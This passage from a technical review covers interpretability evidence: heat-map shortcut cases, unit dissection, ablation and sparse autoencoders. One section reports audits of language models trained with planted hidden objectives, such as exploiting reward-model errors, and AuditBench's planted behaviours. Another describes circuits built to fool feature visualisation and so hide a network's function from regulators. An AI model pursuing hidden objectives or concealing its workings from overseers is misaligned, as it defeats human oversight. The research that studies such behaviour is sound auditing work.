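The two models' heat maps, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, looked completely different. For one horse photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a photographer's tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the data and found similar tags, which the benchmark's creators had not noticed, on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

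When the researchers then edited out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, and the Fisher vector classifier called the car a horse.

The heat map showed the researchers where to look in a dataset too large to check by hand, and the edits established that the classifier relied on the tag. The map alone would have been weak evidence, because Clark and colleagues later found that maps highlight a watermark about as strongly for networks that don't depend on it as for networks that do. Here, though, the deep network's map did not highlight the tag, and the edits confirmed that the network did not depend on it.

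The deep network had a different fault. It accepted only square pictures, so a program padded the others by repeating the pixels at their borders. For aeroplanes, this usually produced strips of plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand, one at a time, without noticing this. They found it with spectral relevance analysis, which computes maps for every picture in a category and automatically groups similar ones for an analyst to examine. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

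### Chest X-rays

In 2020, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of these teams had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. They built a similar dataset from 408 positive X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific articles, and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. In such a dataset, any consistent difference between the two sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

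They trained a network on these images and tested it on X-rays from Spain. It lost half of the performance it had shown on new images from the original sources. A network trained on the Spanish images also did badly on images from the first dataset. To check for other causes, the researchers tried simpler models, which did no better. The gap also remained when they counted only Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19. They therefore had good evidence of shortcuts before they looked at any heat maps.

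The outside test couldn't identify the shortcuts, however. For this, DeGrave and colleagues used three further kinds of evidence:

- **Heat maps.** These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows and the edges of the image.
- **Generated images.** The researchers trained networks to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, but also the letters and the image borders.
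- **Edits.** They swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. According to the classifier, the odds that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose about a million-fold. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the odds more.

The explanations also led to a warning that a network could do well on outside images for the wrong reason. The heat maps had drawn attention to the position of the patient's shoulders, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network that relied on this difference would also pass the outside test.

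DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. This assumes that shortcuts account for all of the half of performance that was lost, but a network might also recognise real signs less well in images from different equipment. They also conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before using such models. The case supports a weaker recommendation, because the researchers already suspected shortcuts from how the datasets were put together.

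*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found shortcuts in another COVID-19 dataset without heat maps. It used classifiers that each detect one property, such as sharpness, and tested whether they could separate positive from negative X-rays. In COVIDx, an early public dataset, both sharpness and contrast separated them, whereas three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut. A whole image can be sharp or blurred, so a heat map may have no particular region to highlight. But this approach also requires someone to think of a property before testing for it.

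### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Julius Adebayo, who had led the work on randomisation tests, later examined whether explanations can reveal a shortcut the user doesn't already suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

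They planted one of three cues in the training images for a single class: a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut to class $j$, they calculated

$$P(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the cue} \mid \text{prediction is not } j \text{ without it})$$

A network with a score above 0.85 counted as a shortcut network, and one below 0.1 for every cue and class as normal. They then compared heat maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ideal map for a shortcut network highlights only the tag. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

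| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on the tag can check its maps for tagged images, and the first row suggests that they will highlight the tag. But the second row shows that she might also reject a good network, because its maps highlight the tag too. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal network were closer to the ideal map than those of the shortcut network (0.76 against 0.71). None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

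The third row represents an engineer who has never thought of the tag and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps won't warn her. This is clearly true of guided backpropagation, but the other two methods' maps were only weakly similar, so the shortcut seemed to make some difference. That difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. However, an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with.

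Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned in advance which shortcuts to look for. The participants saw heat maps (SmoothGrad, an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image), concept scores (TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user defines with example images), the most influential training images, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

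| Shown to participants | Normal network, not warned | Shortcut network, not warned | Shortcut network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group rejected the shortcut network without a warning. But people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated it a point lower than the normal network, while people who saw only predictions rated both networks the same. Calling the explanations ineffective is therefore a little too harsh, although a median rating of 3 would not be low enough to stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

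The warning gave people a definite fault to look for, and it helped those with concept scores, who could see a score for the suspected shortcut itself. It did not change the median for the other two kinds of explanation. A definite purpose seems to help most when the explanation directly answers the user's question.

The horse case is compatible with these results because the tag was visible and common. If a share $s$ of the pictures contain a cue, the chance of meeting it at least once among $n$ random pictures is

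$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

Someone who looks at the heat maps of ten horse pictures has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tagged picture if one in five has a tag, and about a 10% chance if one in a hundred does.

### Why case reports favour successes

Developers who study heat maps and find nothing wrong rarely publish that result. Suppose 100 developers each inspect a model, and ten of the models rely on a serious shortcut. After looking at the maps, the developers suspect eight of these ten models and about 36 of the 90 good ones. They edit some images to test their suspicions, confirm the eight faults and drop the 36 false leads. The published record would contain eight successes and no failures, although more than four in five suspicions were false. The two missed shortcuts would also go unreported, because nobody knows about them.

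False leads might not matter much here, since an edit takes little effort and quickly exposes them. A method with many false alarms can therefore still be a good source of hypotheses. False leads are more dangerous when the developer relies on the map without testing it with an edit. Someone who looks through hundreds of maps for anything odd can come up with many explanations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that the chance of finding a false one that fits the data grows with the number and complexity of the candidates. Missed faults are a more serious problem, and case reports can't show how common they are. The aeroplane padding is a rare known example, because the same team that had missed it later found it by another method.

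### Who uses explanations in organisations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and most of these wanted help with models that performed badly. The other thirty or so described how their organisations had used explanations. Attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values (the scores that SHAP approximates) were its most common version. The users were mostly engineers and data scientists who wanted to debug or check a model before release.

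Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments in detail. Five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people the model made decisions about. Organisations said this was because explanations often disagreed with what experts believed, some took too long to compute, and some risked revealing private data.

This pattern fits the defenders' view that explanations are mainly tools for finding faults. But the interviews record what people used, not whether it helped them find more faults. Many organisations judged explanations by how well they matched experts' intuition, which measures plausibility. In the three deployments for loan officers, analysts and moderators, the criterion was completeness. Exact Shapley values satisfy this criterion for every model, so passing this check shows only that the program calculated the values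 correctly.

Later evidence is mixed. About half of the 34 respondents in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had used explanations for debugging. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel, about the systems that recommend articles. No organisation explicitly reported using explanation algorithms for any purpose, though one participant thought engineers on the team probably used attribution when they needed it.

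These teams mostly debugged by hand. They picked a few users and checked their recommendations, or looked at what similar users had read. Three organisations had built dashboards that let editors monitor the recommendations. At one, the system had linked an article about arson attacks at a synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors pointed out that this might be inappropriate. To notice this, they needed to see the recommendation and know something about the news, but they didn't need to know which words had produced the recommendation.

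The two interview studies don't show that use has declined, because they chose participants differently. Bhatt and colleagues chose most of their interviewees to learn about explanations already in use, while Kareem and colleagues chose news organisations whether or not they used explanations. The later study does suggest that some teams maintaining real systems work without these methods. Their main problems were with data and infrastructure, and several also lacked staff or time.

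### Hidden behaviour in language models

Auditors of language models look for unwanted behaviour that may appear only in unusual circumstances. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find such a fault. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then gave the model to four teams who did not know about this objective.

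Three teams found the planted objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their techniques included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. This shows that people can uncover a planted objective with interpretability among their tools, but not how much interpretability added, because the successful teams also had the training data. The developer ran the exercise itself, on a model its researchers had built for the purpose.

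*AuditBench* (2026) isolates the effect of each tool more clearly. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI agent questions a model over several turns, using whatever tools the experimenters provide, and then says what it thinks the hidden behaviour is. The experimenters change only the tools, so they can measure how much each one adds to the agent's success.

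The agent did best with black-box tools, which send prompts to the model and examine its answers but not its internals. *AuditBench* also describes a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces accurate hypotheses about the behaviour but the agent doesn't use them effectively. Interpretability tools could therefore provide more information than the success rates suggest, and a skilled person might make better use of it. But an auditor choosing a tool needs to know how often it leads to the right answer, and by that measure interpretability tools did not beat well-organised questioning.

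## Inside image networks: whether single units stand for human concepts

An auditor who examines a model's internals needs to know what its parts represent. Many researchers have assumed that an image network trained only on labelled photographs develops detectors for edges in its early layers, for parts such as wheels in later ones, and for whole objects near the output. They have also assumed that each detector is a single unit that a researcher can find and name. Freiesleben and König describe the hope that, once someone has named all the units, the network will turn out to reason with human concepts and nothing about it will remain unexplained.

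The assumption that single units stand for human concepts combines three claims: that the network learns human concepts, that each concept sits in one unit, and that the network uses the unit accordingly. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must respond to instances of the concept (co-activation), and removing or changing it must alter how the concept affects the prediction (functional role). For example, a "wing" unit in a bird classifier should respond to wings, and removing it should make the classifier worse at using wings to classify birds. Much of the early evidence concerned only co-activation.

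### Matching units with labelled regions

The most systematic search for such units is network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a collection of images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to exact regions of the image.
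2. For each unit, mark the places where it responds most strongly, defined as the top 0.5% of its activations over the whole collection.
3. Compare the marked region $M$ with the labelled region $L$ for each concept, using the area they share divided by the area they cover together (intersection over union):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

4. If the best score is above 0.04, name the unit after that concept.

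In AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, units in the first two layers mostly matched colours and textures, while more units in the fifth matched objects and parts. People shown the image patches that activated each unit could interpret 194 of the 256 units in the fifth layer. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatically generated names and 91% of the names written by other people.

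Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of units match concepts as well as single units do. They replaced the fifth layer's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This is good evidence that training tends to align concepts with units. But if the next layer is adjusted to undo the rotation, the network classifies images exactly as before, so a network doesn't need this alignment to perform well.

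The best single example comes from a later paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which studied VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane", yet one unit responded much more strongly to airplanes than to other things. On a different dataset, a simple threshold on this unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would get 50%.

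The threshold for naming a unit is very low, however. Freiesleben objects that Bau's team gave no reason for choosing 0.04, and that even the best examples they showed scored only about 0.3. A score of 0.04 can reflect different amounts of overlap, depending on the size of the labelled region. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels. If the labelled region also covers 100 pixels, a score of 0.04 means that only about 8 of the unit's pixels fall inside it. If the region covers 1,000 pixels, the same score means that about 42 do. Even if all 100 were inside, the unit could not score above 0.1. A low score can therefore come from a poor match or from a unit that marks a small spot on a large object.

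Bau and colleagues reply that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. That justifies using the method to compare networks, but not calling a particular unit a detector. The matches are also rarely one to one. Freiesleben notes that in ResNet, the network with the most matches, up to 37 units matched "airplane", while only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit.

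### Pictures made to excite a unit

Network dissection can find only concepts that someone has labelled. Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, needs no labels. If $a(x)$ is a unit's activation for image $x$, the method searches for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, a(x)$$

The search usually starts from random noise, with extra constraints that make the result look less like noise. Freiesleben writes that Olah and colleagues examined many units this way for their 2020 work on circuits, groups of connected units that carry out a specific function. They concluded that units hold separate concepts, that the connections between units can be seen as logical reasoning with those concepts, and that different networks must develop the same set of concepts to do certain tasks.

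In one difficult case, their own runs on a single unit, with slightly different starting points and objectives, produced pictures resembling cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. They called such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Freiesleben asks how anyone can be sure the unit has a meaning at all when small changes in the procedure give such different pictures. People who expect to find concepts may also overlook textures and small shapes that matter just as much to the unit.

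Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested how often people see objects in these pictures. They showed volunteers 100 generated pictures for each of about 3,300 AlexNet units and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers answered yes for 59.3% of the output units, which were assigned to categories in training, but for only 4.3% of the units in the fifth convolutional layer.

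This is far below the 194 of 256 units that people could interpret in the dissection study. The two AlexNets had different training data, but the questions also differed. Raters in the dissection study saw patches of real photographs and judged whether a given phrase, which could describe a texture or colour, fitted them. Gale's volunteers saw artificial pictures and had to name a common object themselves. They were told to answer no if they saw only a common colour, shape or texture. The share of "interpretable" units therefore depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

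Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualisations can be completely misleading. They added a small circuit to a trained network, with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from artificial pictures. For photographs, the altered unit behaved like the network's "feather" unit. During feature visualisation, the circuit switched to a different unit, so the picture showed a donut. Altering the whole last layer this way hardly changed the network's accuracy on ImageNet (from 69.1% to 68.7%). A company could therefore hide what its units do from a regulator who relied on such pictures.

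Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary network, Inception-V1, because most networks that researchers study have not been tampered with. They used output units, whose correct meaning is known. If the picture for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations it produced resembled those for cat photographs about as little as the activations for photographs of other categories did. The similarity rose in the last third, where the concepts are supposed to be most recognisable. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes photographs. That conclusion is fair for the earlier layers, but the test does not show how well visualisations of units inside the network match those units' responses to photographs.

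They also proved that the most and least exciting images reveal very little about the images in between. A unit with only two input pixels, each between 0 and 1, is enough to see why:

$$a_1 = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad a_2 = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

Both units respond most strongly when both pixels are 1 and least strongly when both are 0, so their visualisations are identical. But for the image $(1, 0)$, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Like the impossibility theorem for importance scores, this is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to someone who also tests the unit on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore, then confirming any findings with other methods.

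### Are units easier to read in larger networks?

Larger networks might have clearer units, because a network with few units may have to use each one for several things, while a larger network could give each thing its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

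For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very little, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. People did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, and they did somewhat worse on the two most recent designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Artificial pictures helped less than real photographs for every network on which the researchers tried them.

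The 80% figure is also generous, because the two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance dropped sharply when they chose less extreme photographs. People can often recognise what a unit's most activating images have in common but still be unable to predict its response to an ordinary image.

This experiment is more relevant to current networks than most of the others, which used AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, all designed between 2012 and 2015. It shows that scale did not make units more readable in the networks it tested. But it does not measure whether the units stand for concepts, since participants could succeed by noticing a colour or texture.

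### How selective is a detector?

If a unit's favourite images all show the same kind of object, it is tempting to call the unit a detector for that object. Gale and colleagues compared several measures of selectivity to see whether the name is justified. One of them, precision, takes the 60 images that excite a unit most and counts how many come from one category. Another, class selectivity, compares the unit's average activation for its favourite category, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all the others, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

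$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

The index is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if the unit responds only to its favourite category. These are the results for an AlexNet unit that responds to Monarch butterflies:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision (share of the top 60 images that show Monarchs) | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity | 0.92 |
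| Share of the 1,241 Monarch images that are among the top 60 | 5% |
| Share of Monarch images with no response at all | 6% |
| Informedness (share of Monarchs accepted plus share of other images rejected, minus 1, at the best threshold) | 0.82 |

The unit's response to Monarchs varies widely, which the two high scores at the top of the table don't show. A strict threshold misses 95% of Monarch images. At the threshold with the best informedness, about 99% of the images that exceed it show something other than a Monarch. Gale and colleagues found the same problem in the other networks they examined, including in three units that network dissection had matched best with buses. They conclude that the hidden layers of these networks contain no object detectors.

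The figure of 99% needs some care, because only about one image in 580 showed a Monarch. An informedness of 0.82 means that the unit correctly rejected at least 82% of the other images, but the ones it wrongly accepted still far outnumbered the Monarchs. The airplane unit would have the same problem in a collection where two images in a thousand show airplanes. If it accepted 85.6% of the airplanes and 14.4% of the other images, only about 1.2% of the images it accepted would show airplanes.

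Both teams can therefore be right, because an airplane usually excites the airplane unit more than another object does, but a strong response from the unit is poor evidence that an airplane is present. Gale and colleagues suggest that a detector should produce more hits than false alarms. For one category in a thousand, this means rejecting more than 99.9% of other images. That is a strict standard for a single unit when later layers combine hundreds or thousands of them, but a person who knows the unit's name and sees it respond will expect it to come close.

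### Switching units off

Selectivity measures describe when a unit responds, but a network may not rely on a unit that responds to wings when it recognises birds. Later layers may give the unit's output almost no weight. Other units may carry the same information, as in the small network whose output was 1 if either of two units was on. Or the unit may respond to something that often appears with wings, such as blue sky, in which case the network is using the sky.

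Researchers test how much a network relies on a unit with ablation, usually by setting the unit's output to zero for every image, without retraining. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether the most selective units were also the most important. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the harm from ablating it was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, mostly because of the early layers. In an ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

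Morcos and colleagues also found that removing units harmed networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, much more than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, the five that did best on new images tolerated the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Dependence on single units may therefore be partly a sign of memorisation. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

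Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing a single unit. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed one unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point drop in one category lowers the average over 365 categories by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" category by 50 points. Class selectivity predicted the damage to individual categories fairly well, but not the damage to overall accuracy.

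Picking the worst-hit of 365 categories exaggerates the damage, because some category will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random mixtures of units, which caused smaller drops in the worst-hit category than real units did. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a unit's dissection scores which category's accuracy would fall most without it. With 365 possible answers, the classifier was right for 39% of the units in networks it had not seen. This is much better evidence than co-activation alone, because it connects what a unit responds to with what the network uses it for.

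Removing several units at once has a much larger effect. In their VGG-16 study, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much each mattered to the category "ski resort". The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
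| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other categories. On average, removing a category's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, close to chance. The network therefore recognises each scene mainly with a small group of units, many of which respond to things a person would associate with the scene. However, the researchers chose the 20 units by their effect, not by whether they matched a concept, so the experiment does not establish that every important unit stands for one.

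These results conflict with one of Freiesleben's arguments. He estimates that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would probably have only a minor effect on how well it recognises airplanes, because removing single units has a small effect on average. But if the units can compensate for one another, removing all of them may have a much larger effect than the single-unit results suggest. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) also note in *Selectivity considered harmful* that redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading. Nobody appears to have removed those 37 units, but the VGG-16 experiment makes a minor effect seem less likely.

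Freiesleben says he would accept that a network represents human concepts if its units responded to the concepts and removing those units destroyed the concepts' role. An image generator comes closer to meeting this standard than any classifier. Bau and colleagues removed 20 "tree" units from a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree area disappeared while other objects stayed intact, and the network filled in parts of the buildings that the trees had covered. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors where a door was plausible, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky. Each change still took a group of units, and some of the trees remained.

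Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether it had to learn selective units to work. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by rewarding or penalising class selectivity during training. Freiesleben reports that reducing selectivity could improve accuracy, while increasing it reduced accuracy. Selective units may matter more at the beginning of training, because *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that removing them does more damage in the early epochs than later.

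These selectivity experiments all tested categories, but the assumption is about concepts. A unit that responds only to snow can help the network recognize ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so its class selectivity may be low. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a concept tended to be important to many categories. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for categories, so their results don't rule out units of this kind.

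### Three reasons for doubt

Freiesleben and König give three reasons to doubt that networks develop human concepts by accident.

**Dropout spreads information.** Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, which discourages the network from depending on any one of them. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this effect by applying dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where single units became much less important to particular categories and far fewer matched a concept. But units in the layer below became more important to particular categories, apparently to compensate. When Bau's team removed dropout from AlexNet's final layers, where it is normally used, the network had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors, the opposite of what we would expect if dropout spreads information across units.

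A network can also become robust to dropout by copying a unit. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffled labels withstood the removal of units up to the share that dropout had removed in training, but deteriorated quickly beyond it. This fits the idea that they had made just enough copies. Several copies of an airplane unit would count against the claim that each concept has one unit, but each copy could still be easy to interpret. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, would have been a better example for Freiesleben and König, because it reduced class selectivity in the experiments by Morcos's team and the number of matching concepts in those by Bau's.

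**Co-activation does not establish a causal role.** Freiesleben and König write that cutting a "wing" unit changes a bird classifier's performance only marginally or not at all. This is correct for the effect of single units on overall accuracy. It is wrong as a general claim about groups of units or about particular categories, where removing one unit can lower accuracy by up to 50 points. Their methodological point is still right, because neither a dissection score nor a picture shows what a unit does, and researchers had to ablate units to find out.

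People share concepts partly because they need to talk to one another and because they perform many different tasks. Neither reason applies to a network that only sorts photographs, and it can often use a shortcut instead. This argument is hard to test, but some of the evidence supports it. Bau and colleagues compared networks trained on human labels with networks trained on tasks that need no labels, such as restoring colour to a photograph. The networks trained without labels developed many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Labels are a product of human communication, so it still indirectly influences networks trained on them.

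However, the generator learned from unlabelled pictures, and a version trained on kitchens had 19 units in one layer that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects. Other demands may also produce selective units. Gale and colleagues describe small networks with memory that developed perfectly selective units for letters or words, but only when they had to remember several words at once. The researchers who built them think that separate units keep the items from blending together. These networks were tiny compared with image classifiers, so size might also explain the difference. Even so, a network can apparently develop units that match human categories without having to communicate.

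### Concepts spread across units

Defenders of learned concepts can give up the claim about single units. A concept might instead correspond to a direction, a particular combination of activations across many units. The rotation test doesn't count against this, because it used random directions rather than directions fitted to examples of a concept.

TCAV, the source of the concept scores in the experiment with dog classifiers, looks for such directions. As Freiesleben explains, the researcher collects images with and without a concept, records a layer's activations for each image, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction $v$ at right angles to the dividing boundary represents the concept. The researcher then moves the activations $h$ a little way along $v$ and observes how the score $f$ for a class changes:

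$$\frac{f(h + \varepsilon v) - f(h)}{\varepsilon}$$

Using this method, Kim and colleagues found that one network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines and another associated aprons with women. Freiesleben accepts this as evidence that networks learn some human concepts. This evidence is stronger than showing that a probe can read a concept from the activations, because the researcher also changes the activations and measures the effect on the output.

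The direction may still represent something other than the intended concept. If the basketballs are the only orange objects in the example images, a direction meant to represent "basketball" could just as well represent "orange". Like probes, these directions need to be compared with untrained controls.

Networks also use patterns that people don't. In one example, adding noise too faint for people to notice makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that some of the patterns behind such errors are reliable clues in ordinary photographs, including fine textures that people ignore. Later layers of a trained network are often useful for new tasks, which shows that they contain more than quirks of one dataset, but useful features need not match human concepts. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn a mixture of human and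 non-human concepts, and speculates that most of them are non-human.

TCAV can't settle this because it needs examples of a concept, and nobody can supply examples of a concept they don't have. Sparse autoencoders extract directions from a network without such examples, but someone then has to work out what each direction means.

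## Inside language models: whether extracted features are learned concepts

A layer of a language model often has only a few thousand units, far fewer than the topics, names and grammatical patterns the model has to handle, so most concepts can't have a unit of their own. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction, provided that only a few concepts are active at once. This hypothesis, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes, led many researchers to study directions instead of individual units.

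### Three concepts in two dimensions

A layer with two units has room for three concepts if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

$$f_{\text{law}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_{\text{French}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_{\text{baseball}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To measure how active a concept is, one multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in the concept's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero.

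| Concepts in the text | Activations | Law | French | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Law and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measurement is exact when one concept is present, gives half the correct strength when two are present, and fails completely when all three are. Neither unit has a single meaning. The first goes up for law and down for French and baseball, so a researcher would call it polysemantic.

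The example also shows why the directions are hard to find. The activations (0.5, 0.87) could represent law and French together, or a single concept, "French law", with its own direction, and a researcher can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the activations $x$ of one layer by way of a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of which are zero:

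$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, computes how active each extracted feature is, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder holds one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds them up to get the copy $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1\,\big]$$

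The first term is the error in the copy, and the second is a sparsity penalty on the sum of the activations. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy worse. TopK, a newer design, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, or 32 for every unit in the layer. Between 80 and 320 of these features were active at a time.

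To reproduce (0.5, 0.87) from separate features for law and French, the autoencoder needs two activations of 1, which add a penalty of $2\lambda$ to the loss, whereas a single "French law" feature adds only $\lambda$. If the two concepts often occur together, the penalty therefore favours merging them, even if the language model uses them separately.

### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can inspect 73,728 features by hand, so researchers have language models label them. Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure:

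1. Collect up to 15 passages in which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what they have in common, such as "sentiment terms".
3. Give the description to a second copy of the model, along with 50 other passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Ask it which passages activate the feature. The share of correct answers is the label's score.

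The label is a hypothesis, and this is a fairly easy test of it. Random passages are seldom close to the concept, so a label can be much too broad and still score well. The label "legal citations" would probably score well for a feature that responds only to country names in court citations. The even split between the two kinds of passage also hides how rare most features are. A label can score well even if most of the passages that fit it don't activate the feature, as with the Monarch butterfly unit.

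Papers often call such features "concepts" without defining the word, a fault under the checklist of Moshkovitz and colleagues. A reader who sees a feature labelled "legal citations" might take any of four claims from it:

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
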